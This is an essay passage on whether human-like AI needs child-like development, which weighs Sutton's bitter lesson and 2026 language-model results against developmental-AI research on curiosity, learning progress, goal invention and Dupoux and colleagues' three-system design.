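Language models first learn by predicting text, without a body or anyone to play with them or point things out. Yet by December 2026 they were proving theorems and finishing programming tasks that take skilled people more than a day. They are therefore the hardest case for premise 6, which recommends building human-like AI through development. They may also seem to undermine premise 4, because their developers mostly train them on fixed text rather than among people who keep changing the rules.

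### The bitter lesson

The objection is older than today's models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but later progress slows or stops.

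The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Researchers had tried to make machines work the way they thought their own minds worked, and Sutton calls this effort a colossal waste of their time.

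Some versions of premise 6 do poorly by this standard. Sutton advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, so he would presumably oppose hand-designed equipment for learning from people. Curiosity fits his advice better, because a drive to explore is a general method for finding things out, and he wants builders to supply such methods.

In Sutton's examples, unlike in the human niche, the problem also stayed the same while computers got faster. The rules of chess did not change during the decades it took to beat the world champion. But however fast a computer is, it cannot work out from last year's records which greeting the children at a school adopted this morning, though a general method supplied with recent information might. Sutton's lesson and premise 4 could both be right, because the lesson is about how to build a learner and the premise is about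 what the learner has to cope with.

### What models could do by late 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

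METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of about two.

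The third result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, though *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it needed a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

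Machines, then, can match people at mathematics, programming or unfamiliar puzzles without a childhood. This removes one reason to think that development is necessary, but it doesn't refute Oudeyer, who had only called developmental AI promising.

The results are weaker evidence against premise 4. The Navier–Stokes equations don't vary between cultures or from year to year. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Oudeyer's playground, because the player has to work out unexplained rules, but the games contain no people and don't depend on anything people learn from their culture. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving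 on such tasks too, but developers find it harder to train them where nobody can quickly check success, as in much of social life.

### Learning from the cultural record

Defenders of Oudeyer can reply that language models had no childhood but still learned from human culture. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which is very useful even though it leaves out most of the detail. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing into something other people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and on the ratings workers gave the model's answers during training.

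This reply supports premises 2 and 3. If much of human ability lies in language, mathematics and other cognitive tools, a very different kind of learner should be able to acquire a good deal of it from the written record, as language models have. For the same reason, language models only partly support Sutton's argument. Their training method is general and uses vast amounts of computation, as he recommended, but they learn much that people had already discovered, and he wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

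Farrell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that large models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. They wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still very far from the human capacity to act on a changing world, revise beliefs in light of evidence and set new goals. They added that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. The same is true in Rogers's fishing village, where copying is useless unless someone searches.

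The comparison of language models to card catalogues has aged badly, since language models have now proved theorems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, explored unfamiliar games, wrote down their rules in its own shorthand and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A 2026 follow-up essay, *AI as Social Technology*, still calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". The point about motivation is easier to defend, since people posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before any AI agent worked on it.

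Dependence on culture alone doesn't separate models from people. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research that maps a scientific field from its publications and uses the map to predict which discoveries two groups will make independently at nearly the same time. If such predictions work, scientists also depend heavily on the ideas around them. It would then be inconsistent to credit a model's discoveries entirely to culture but a scientist's entirely to the scientist.

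Guilbeault and colleagues call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture. As a mirror, it lets researchers measure patterns in what large groups of people think, even if it doesn't reproduce any one person's reasoning step by step. As an engine, it produces text and images that people read, copy and argue about. They suggest that AI therefore makes culture easier to measure but harder to forecast, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The analogy is loose, and they don't derive this claim as a law. But if they are right, language models are adding to the changes that a machine must cope with under premise 4.

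Machines can also get far without much help from the human record when the task has a built-in way to keep score. Sutton gives part of the credit for success in Go to self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe AlphaGo's strategies as alien to human culture, citing its highly unconventional move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. A Go program can count territory to see who won, but a program that wrote funeral speeches for itself would have no such way to find out whether it had comforted anyone. The cultural record is therefore probably most important in the areas Oudeyer cares about.

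### The niche of a language model

If every intelligence suits a niche, a language model's strengths and weaknesses should reflect its niche. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Embers of Autoregression*, although they wrote about the problem a system developed to solve rather than its niche. Their biological example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later. It remembers places better than its relative the scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden seeds.

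McCoy and colleagues tested models trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They therefore expected the models to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer was likely text, even where likelihood should make no difference.

One of their eleven tasks was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The procedure is the same for any message. They took 100 sentences from a news site. One was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Then they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled most of the words to produce nonsense.

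Bayes' rule explains why likelihood might matter anyway. A system that picks the most probable output for a given input is in effect comparing

P(input | output) × P(output)

for each candidate. The first factor is how well the candidate fits the coded message, and the second is how common it is as text. If a model decoded perfectly, every wrong candidate would score zero on the first factor and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose it is slightly unsure of its decoding, so that the coded letters fit "Annathon" only nine times as well as "Annabeth". If "Annabeth" is 20 times as common, it wins by 20 to 9. GPT-4 made exactly this substitution in one of the tests.

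A year later, the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports much better scores but the same pattern.

| Task | Model | Correct when the answer is likely text | Correct when it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
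| Decoding a shift cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | o1 | 92% | 47% |

The difference in performance between common and rare tasks shrank more. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it did far more reasoning with second letters. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

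Traces of this persist in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to simple questions. In about 8% of these answers, the model either answered a more familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or accepted a false premise. The share is small, but this kind of mistake matters in Oudeyer's niche, for example when a newcomer plays tag by the standard rules at a school that has changed them.

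These experiments support premise 1 better than most of the animal comparisons because researchers know what the models learned from and predicted their errors. They don't show that the models' niche limits them permanently. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and further training to reason has already greatly reduced the difference.

### Whose culture the text represents

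Internet text represents human culture unevenly, so a system that favours likely text will tend to favour whatever is most common in that sample. Farrell and colleagues warn that large models could make culture more uniform because they are most accurate in the situations most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

*Rashid* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence. In its test, GPT-5.1 received coded text with some worked examples and word meanings, and had to decode the text and then translate it into English. The hidden languages included Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, but the model consistently guessed English for all four, and its decoding was close to random. It may have defaulted to English because English is so common in the training data. The request for an English translation could also have suggested it, so the experiment doesn't establish the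 cause.

Skew in training text probably matters more for abstract ideas than for concrete ones. Guilbeault and colleagues report that words for concrete things are more likely than abstract words to have similar meanings in different languages. A model that has read mostly English may therefore understand what a Turkish speaker means by "spoon" but be less reliable about what she considers respectful or fair, and norms depend heavily on abstract ideas like these.

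Other parts of culture hardly appear in text. The Netsilik taught Amundsen to hunt seals by showing him, and children don't write down the rules of each week's new playground game. Training on more of the internet would correct an imbalance between languages only if speakers of the smaller ones had written enough, and it would add little about what people learn by watching and joining in. A robot that lived among people could in principle learn what nobody has written down, which is a better argument for developmental AI than any general claim that machines need a childhood.

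### Being right once and being right every time

A model that solves famous problems is still hard to rely on if it sometimes miscounts coffee cups, yet people often judge models by their best work. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to test models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

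They ran every question six times on each model. From the results they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
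| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small differences on one try become large differences over 16 tries. Each model got at least one version right in nearly every group, so it usually had some ability to do the task. About half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries.

The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four testers could answer. A person with that score whose mistakes were independent would get all four versions of a question right only about 68% of the time, with one try at each. Nobody tested people on the full set of repeated questions. The questions also overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because at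 least one earlier model had already failed each of them.

The exam does show that people and models fail at different things. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on questions about pictures (84%), while models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the order of difficulty for models was close to the reverse of the order for people. The two sets of questions differed, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the scores.

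### Human-level and human-like

Language models and people can therefore get the same scores while thinking very differently. Han and colleagues point out more generally that behaving like a human doesn't require thinking like one. Psychological experiments give some idea of the differences.

In one experiment, people choose between two options with uncertain payoffs after seeing more outcomes from one than from the other. Trying the less familiar option makes more sense with six choices left than with one, because there is time to use what they learn. People choose it about 10 percentage points more often when they have six choices left. All eight models in *CogJev* (2026) shifted less than people did. The same tendency would matter in an office, where a newcomer has more reason to work with different colleagues and try different habits if she is staying for a year than if she is leaving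 on Friday.

Models also seem to express less uncertainty than people do. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares human and model ratings of how likely a conclusion is. People gave many ratings near the middle of the scale, while most model ratings were at the high or low end.

Such differences are serious for Oudeyer's project of using AI to understand people, but for premise 4 they matter only when they make a machine fail among people. A model that understood jokes in a strange way would still meet the requirement if it could tell which jokes were acceptable at work. The social tests of 2026 suggest that models can often handle social problems, but not yet consistently.

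### Keeping up after training

The harder question for premise 4 is what happens when the human world changes after training ends. A model's weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once people start using it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) conclude that AI models "once deployed, learn essentially *nothing*". Engineers do the learning for them by collecting new data and training a new version. Dupoux and colleagues point out that a larger training set can't solve this, because real life always contains unfamiliar cases and keeps changing.

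Their conclusion is right about the weights but too strong about the whole system, because a model can also use anything in its context, the text and images available to it during a task. ARC-AGI-3 measures this directly by giving models new games whose rules were not in their training. GPT-6 Astra learned those rules as it played, with no change to its weights.

How well this works depends on what the system keeps. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The special setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. At the same level of effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that the company had already found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn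 was closer to memory loss. In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with its reasoning preserved.

Language models can also become less reliable as tasks get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models of that year on repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters one after another. The chance of a perfect result was high for short sequences but fell steeply beyond a certain length. A model that can hold a long history in context may therefore still fail to use all of it accurately.

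Stored memory carries information from one session to the next, usually as notes or summaries. Its weakness is that a person or the model itself has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. Summaries did not bring the older models in Goel and Zhu's role play up to human level, but the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that better memory could close part of the gap.

With retrieval, the system searches documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. This suits changes that somebody records promptly, such as a new tax rate or a company's revised leave policy. It is less useful for a norm that everyone in the office follows but nobody has written down. Retrieval also doesn't change the model's general habits, so the system may find the new rule and still follow the old one.

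Continual learning would go further by changing the model's weights without erasing what it already knew. Some systems now adapt to each new puzzle while working on it, and Faisal attributes part of the year's progress on the ARC tests to this adaptation. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. But adapting to one puzzle is easier than building up knowledge over years, because the system can discard what it learned when the puzzle ends.

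Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with one part that learns by watching, another that learns by acting and a third that decides when to use each. They take the idea from children, who switch between ways of learning on their own. A toddler with a new toy may try it at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions. Their paper describes a plan, not a working system, so it shows where prominent critics think the field should go, but not that the approach would work better than the alternatives.

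Developers keep models current by replacing them. Of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison, 16 came out between the end of July and late November 2026. A new release doesn't necessarily contain recent data, but at this pace developers could in principle keep up with most changes in slang, law or technology. Collins and colleagues' simulations suggested that updating more often than changes in the world require adds little.

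Replacing a model works least well for changes that concern only a few people. Developers will not train a new model because one family has stopped speaking to an uncle or one team has changed how it runs meetings. An assistant has to learn about such changes during use, from the people involved, and in 2026 it does so mainly through context and stored notes. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite research in which a model trained on text from an earlier period forecast the arguments that political partisans would make in later crises. Old text can therefore help a model anticipate some changes across a whole society, but it contains no information about recent changes in a particular family or team.

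## How could a machine learn the way a child develops?

An assistant that could notice on its own when a family or team had changed its habits would need to decide what to watch, what to try and whom to ask. Children make such decisions all day, mostly without instructions. Developmental AI, the remedy in premise 6, aims to teach machines to do the same by giving them curiosity, contact with people, and a body. Researchers have mostly studied these three separately, and have studied curiosity the longest.

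### Curiosity as learning progress

A curious machine needs a rule for choosing what to do next. Oudeyer's group uses learning progress, which in its simplest form is how much a learner's error on an activity has recently fallen. Suppose a robot tries to predict what will happen in four activities. The table shows the share of its predictions that were wrong in earlier attempts and in the latest ones.

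| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Shaking a rattle | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Dropping a spoon | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Watching static on a screen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot that looks for the largest prediction error will watch the static forever, because static is noise and the robot's predictions will never improve. If it looks for progress in its predictions instead, it will shake the rattle. Once it has mastered the rattle, its progress falls to zero and the blocks become the most interesting activity. The robot therefore works through the activities in a sensible order, although nobody has told it which are easy and which are impossible.

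Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warned that noise is a practical problem for real robots. A robot that seeks unpredictable events might keep running into a wall because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce. They also found a flaw in earlier measures of learning progress, which compared a robot's latest errors with those just before, even if it had switched activities. If the robot in the table stopped watching static and dropped a spoon, its error would fall from 0.90 to 0.05, and it would seem to have made enormous progress without learning anything. The remedy is to compare errors only between similar situations.

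They tested the idea in the Playground Experiment, which put a robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to handle. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Because the researchers had chosen what lay on the mat, the experiment shows that learning progress can determine the order in which a robot explores a given set of activities, but not that the same rule could guide a whole childhood.

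Researchers still disagree about the formula. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the sign of the change, so that a rise in error counts as much as a fall. If the robot forgot how spoons behave and its error rose from 0.05 to 0.20, the simple formula would give −0.15 and steer it away from spoons. The absolute value, 0.15, would send it back to practise. This version suits a changing social world better, because a child whose friends have changed the rules of tag will start making mistakes at it. But it is also more likely to reward random noise. If the error on static rose by chance from 0.88 to 0.92, the static would score 0.04, which is higher than the score for the blocks.

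### Babbling before imitation

Curiosity may also help explain how children begin to learn from other people. *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines* (Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2014) describes a simulated learner with a vocal tract, an ear and control of the muscles involved. The learner chose its own vocal experiments to improve its control of sound as fast as possible. It could also hear sounds made by simulated peers.

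The learner first worked out how to produce a voice, then made unarticulated sounds, and finally produced simple syllables. Its peers had little influence on what it practised at first, but it later began to imitate them. The researchers had not programmed this sequence, and Oudeyer told Eppe that it closely resembled the stages of vocal development in infants.

Dupoux and colleagues note that infants' first sounds don't resemble the speech around them and that children with hearing loss make them too, which fits the early part of this account. But a model that reproduces the order of events shows only that curiosity could produce it. Maturing muscles or an inborn interest in voices might produce a similar order. Oudeyer himself describes the results as hypotheses about children that other experiments have to test.

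If curiosity works this way, a child may not need a separate instinct for when to start imitating. She could start when copying others becomes the fastest way to improve. This would support Heyes's view that people learn to imitate, although the model doesn't cover all the skills she and Tomasello disagree about.

### Do people follow their progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 382 adults. Participants guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined which food they liked. In the second, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third, the answer depended on both. In the last family, the food was random.

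Everyone tried each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could for a test at the end. The other 186 could play with whichever family they liked. The groups divided their time as follows.

| Rule for the food | Told to learn for a test | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features | 19.3% | 21.4% |
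| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people trying hardest to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other, a mistake that learning progress should prevent. Some of them may have already mastered the other families. The group as a whole still learned more, with 88 of the 196 mastering all three learnable rules, compared with 52 of the 186 who chose freely. People who challenged themselves moderately had the best final scores.

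Statistical models fitted the participants' choices best when the models included learning progress. But people also paid attention to how often they were right, and used this to avoid easy tasks. So adults seem to monitor their progress but rely on it less strictly than the robot in the table does.

Young children show a similar mixture. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 Dutch four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and that offered more learning progress. Those who cared more about progress also tended to learn better. This is good evidence that children use something like learning progress, but it doesn't show that a machine needs it.

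### Inventing goals out of words

An agent can use learning progress to rank activities, but not to come up with them. Children make up most of their own activities, such as walking home without stepping on any cracks. Researchers call an agent that sets its own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Earlier autotelic agents could usually aim only for results similar to ones they had already seen.

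*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) used language to get round this limit. Its agent, IMAGINE, is a hand that can move around a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow. A scripted program acts as a caregiver. It lays out the objects the agent needs for its chosen goal, along with some distractions, and afterwards describes what the agent has achieved, but it never gives orders or rewards.

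The agent uses these descriptions in three steps:

1. It treats each description it hears as a goal it could aim for, and learns to judge for itself whether a scene matches the description.
2. It compares sentences. After hearing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it concludes that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other.
3. It swaps words to make new goals. "Grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree", and the agent tries to do it.

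The caregiver talked about growing animals but never about growing plants. In this world animals grow if they get food or water, while plants need water. Before the agents began inventing goals, they brought plants food and water equally often. Once they began setting themselves the goal of growing plants, they judged their own success and rewarded themselves only for bringing water, and they gradually brought more of it.

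The researchers tested the agents on goals that the caregiver had never described. Agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Fewer than half of the invented goals were achievable. For example, some agents tried to grow furniture by feeding it. But goals made of random words brought no significant improvement, so the invented goals had to make some sense to help.

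The agents needed the caregiver just for the early part of training. Agents that heard descriptions only in the first tenth of their training, and then drew on them to invent goals and practice alone, did better on the unfamiliar goals than agents that heard descriptions throughout but invented no goals.

However, invention helped only because the researchers had built the agent to consider each object separately. An agent that considered the whole scene at once succeeded on 15% of the unfamiliar goals with invention and 17% without it. The world also had just 256 achievable goals, and its grammar was so regular that swapping words often worked. English is less regular, so someone who had learned "catch a bus" and "catch a cold" would make mistakes by treating buses and colds as interchangeable.

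### From conversation to inner speech

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) turned this approach into a wider research programme in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*. They draw on two founders of developmental psychology, Jean Piaget, who emphasised how children set themselves problems and learn by acting on physical things, and Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children first do with other people and only later manage alone. Most goal-setting agents were based on Piaget's ideas, and they wanted to add Vygotsky's.

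Suppose a boy is doing a jigsaw and his father says, "Find the edges first." With this help, the boy can finish a puzzle that would otherwise be too hard. The next time, he may say "edges first" aloud to himself, and later only think it. In Vygotsky's account, the child has turned a conversation into a tool for thinking, and Oudeyer understands cognitive tools the same way.

To do the same, an artificial agent would have to use what others say, for instance to group objects or break a task into steps, and then produce such speech for itself when nobody is there to help. IMAGINE does a little of both, since it learns from descriptions and then composes its own. Reasoning models now generate long passages of text before they answer, which resembles inner speech, but they didn't learn to do this by internalising a caregiver's advice.

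Colas and colleagues also suggest that agents could consult language models as imperfect models of human culture. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen could learn that knives are probably in a drawer, without searching every cupboard. But received ideas can also discourage the search for alternatives. They cite the belief in an Earth-centred universe, which delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They therefore want agents to be able to test a language model's answers, correct them and share the corrections with others.

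This comes much closer to Oudeyer's niche than a robot alone on a play mat does, but it is a proposal, and much of the work remains to be done. The paper lists building rich social worlds for agents as an open challenge, and suggests that it may require help from the video game industry. Agents would also need to pursue goals that take years, whereas most agents in 2022 pursued goals that lasted a single short episode.

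### Choosing among 25,000 goals

An agent that can put goals into words soon has far too many. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 25,000 goals in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and 80% of the combinations are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants, which come earlier in the food chain. The agent can grow a carnivore in only about 25 of the 25,000 goals.

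The agent had 500,000 attempts, or 20 per goal if it spread them evenly. This is too few to measure learning progress well on each goal separately. MAGELLAN instead uses a language model to estimate the agent's chance of success from the wording of the goal. When the agent gets better at growing one herbivore, the estimate rises for similar goals too. MAGELLAN compares the current estimate for each goal with an older one, and the agent practises goals in proportion to the absolute difference. The agent also picks some goals at random, because it can't make progress on goals it never tries.

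Among the methods without expert help, only MAGELLAN brought the agent to at least 90% success in every category. It also predicted success on goals the agent had never practised, with an average error of 0.11. A method that tracked each goal separately had an error of 0.53, because it had no data on a goal until the agent had tried it.

Another method, in which the researchers had sorted the goals by type beforehand, learned faster than MAGELLAN. All the impossible goals were in a single group, which the agent could quickly learn to ignore. Evidently, a teacher who knows the subject can still save a curious learner a lot of time. In the human niche, people often do this for children by steering them away from hopeless projects.

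### Learning a game with and without advice

People usually learn from both advice and experience. A child new to a playground listens to what the other children tell her about a game, joins in, and revises her ideas when something surprises her. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a model of this process and compared it with 120 people on ten simple video games. Each game appeared as a grid of coloured squares, and players had to work out what the colours did and how to win. Some players learned only by playing, while others also read a message from an earlier player, either a person or a copy of the model.

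The model keeps 20 guesses about the complete rules of the game, each written as a small program that it can run to see what would happen. It judges each set of rules, T, by its experience E and the advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

The last factor favours simple rules. P(E | T) measures how well the rules explain what has happened so far. A language model estimates P(L | T), the chance that someone who believed those rules would have written that advice.

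Suppose a player thinks yellow squares are equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and then reads "avoid yellow". If someone who believed yellow was deadly would be nine times as likely to write this as someone who believed it was harmless, the player should now be 90% sure that yellow is deadly. If she then touches a yellow square and survives, she should reject the rule that yellow always kills, despite the advice, because her survival would be impossible if the rule were true.

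Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. It helped most where the rules were obscure, and least where players mainly needed quick reactions. In four of the games, warnings about dangers reduced deaths by 37% to 67%. People learned about as well from the model's messages as from human ones. The model had more trouble with human messages, which included remarks such as "orange is like terminator".

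About 11% of human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a copy of the model read a false warning about green blocks, and both avoided the blocks completely for their first three attempts. Other players touched them about five times on average in the same period. A learner who believes a warning has little reason to test it, so experience can't correct the error. The model couldn't judge whether an adviser was reliable, although children can to some extent.

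The researchers also tried a standard reinforcement learning program, which failed to complete a single level, and a language model playing directly, which never completed more than one level of any game. The language model result is out of date, because the language models of late 2026 can work out unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. The researchers' own model started with a list of the kinds of object and rule that a game could contain, whereas a child in a new playground has no such list, and the rules there may change while she is learning them.

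### How much does a body matter?

The agents in these language experiments need little or no body. IMAGINE has a simulated hand, and the agent in Little-Zoo reads and acts entirely in text. This is compatible with Oudeyer's view, in his interview with Eppe, that a body matters more in some niches than in others.

In the human niche, he said, people have to control a body in a physical world, but bodies evolved in ways that make this easier. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of babies, who are born short-sighted and whose muscles tend to work together in groups. So at first they have less detail to take in and fewer separate movements to control.

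Oudeyer also concluded that a system without a body like ours would have great difficulty understanding language the way people do, because many words describe what a body can do and what happens when it acts. A shelf, for example, is "within reach" only for someone whose arms are long enough.

Language models have since learned to use such words well without having arms. They may understand the words differently from people, but for a machine at work this matters only where it causes mistakes. An assistant that arranges meetings may never make a mistake for this reason, but a robot that helps an elderly man out of bed has to know what "gently" means for its own motors. By Oudeyer's own standard, then, a builder should decide what the machine is for before deciding on its body.

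### Watching, acting and switching between them

Dupoux and colleagues' plan of March 2026 is the most complete recent design for a machine that learns like a child. It has three parts, which they call Systems A, B and M.

System A learns by observing. Between 6 and 12 months, babies get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language and worse at telling apart foreign ones, just from what they hear. Language models learn this way during their initial training on text. But a system that only observes can't choose what to look at next, and it struggles to tell causation from correlation. For example, someone who only watched people would see umbrellas and wet streets together, and might wonder whether the umbrellas make the streets wet.

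System B learns by acting. Babies learn to walk this way, rolling, crawling and falling over until something works, rather than by copying adults. Such an agent can discover causes, for example by opening an umbrella on a dry day and seeing that this doesn't make it rain, but it may need an enormous number of attempts.

Each system can compensate for the other's weakness. System A can predict what an action would do, so System B doesn't have to try everything. System B can turn the head or pick up a toy, which gives System A better things to observe. Curiosity connects them, because System A's errors or progress can reward System B.

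System M selects which system should learn, from what, and when. It monitors signals such as uncertainty, surprise, pain or a face looking at the learner. System M would make these choices during the machine's life, whereas engineers make most of them in advance in today's AI.

The three systems depend on one another, which makes them hard to start. System B needs a useful picture of the world from System A, which needs good data from System B, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals inherit a starting point from evolution, so Dupoux and colleagues propose an artificial version:

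1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of genes. It specifies System M and the initial state of Systems A and B.
2. The agent lives a simulated life. Systems A and B learn throughout it, while System M stays fixed.
3. At the end, a score measures how well the agent did over its whole life.
4. A search procedure adjusts φ to improve the score, and new lives begin.

People would design only the score and the simulated environments. Premise 1 implies that the environments matter a great deal, because agents that evolved without other agents around them would have no reason to develop an interest in faces or advice. Dupoux and colleagues want environments to become gradually more varied and unpredictable. They count learning through communication among the more advanced abilities of System M, and say that including social agents or teachers is especially difficult at scale. Oudeyer sees the social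 world as the main problem human minds have to solve, so he would have reason to include other agents early.

A fixed System M is also slightly at odds with premise 3, since people learn some of their learning methods from their culture. Schoolchildren, for example, learn to take notes and revise for exams. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a fixed controller could still direct the learner's attention to teachers, from whom it could learn new methods.

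### Cost, scale and missing results

The evolutionary loop would require a lot of computation because each simulated life provides only one data point for adjusting φ. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives, each with millions of examples, which comes to at least a trillion examples. If each life included a five-year childhood, a million lives would take five million years in real time. The simulator would have to run far faster than the real world while remaining realistic enough to support a child's development.

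A builder could avoid some of this difficulty by starting with a trained language model, as Gaven and colleagues did. The machine would then start with a great deal of human culture and use curiosity only to extend it. This is probably more practical for an engineer, but it makes the machine a worse model of a child, who is born without that knowledge. Colas and colleagues avoided trained language models in IMAGINE for that reason.

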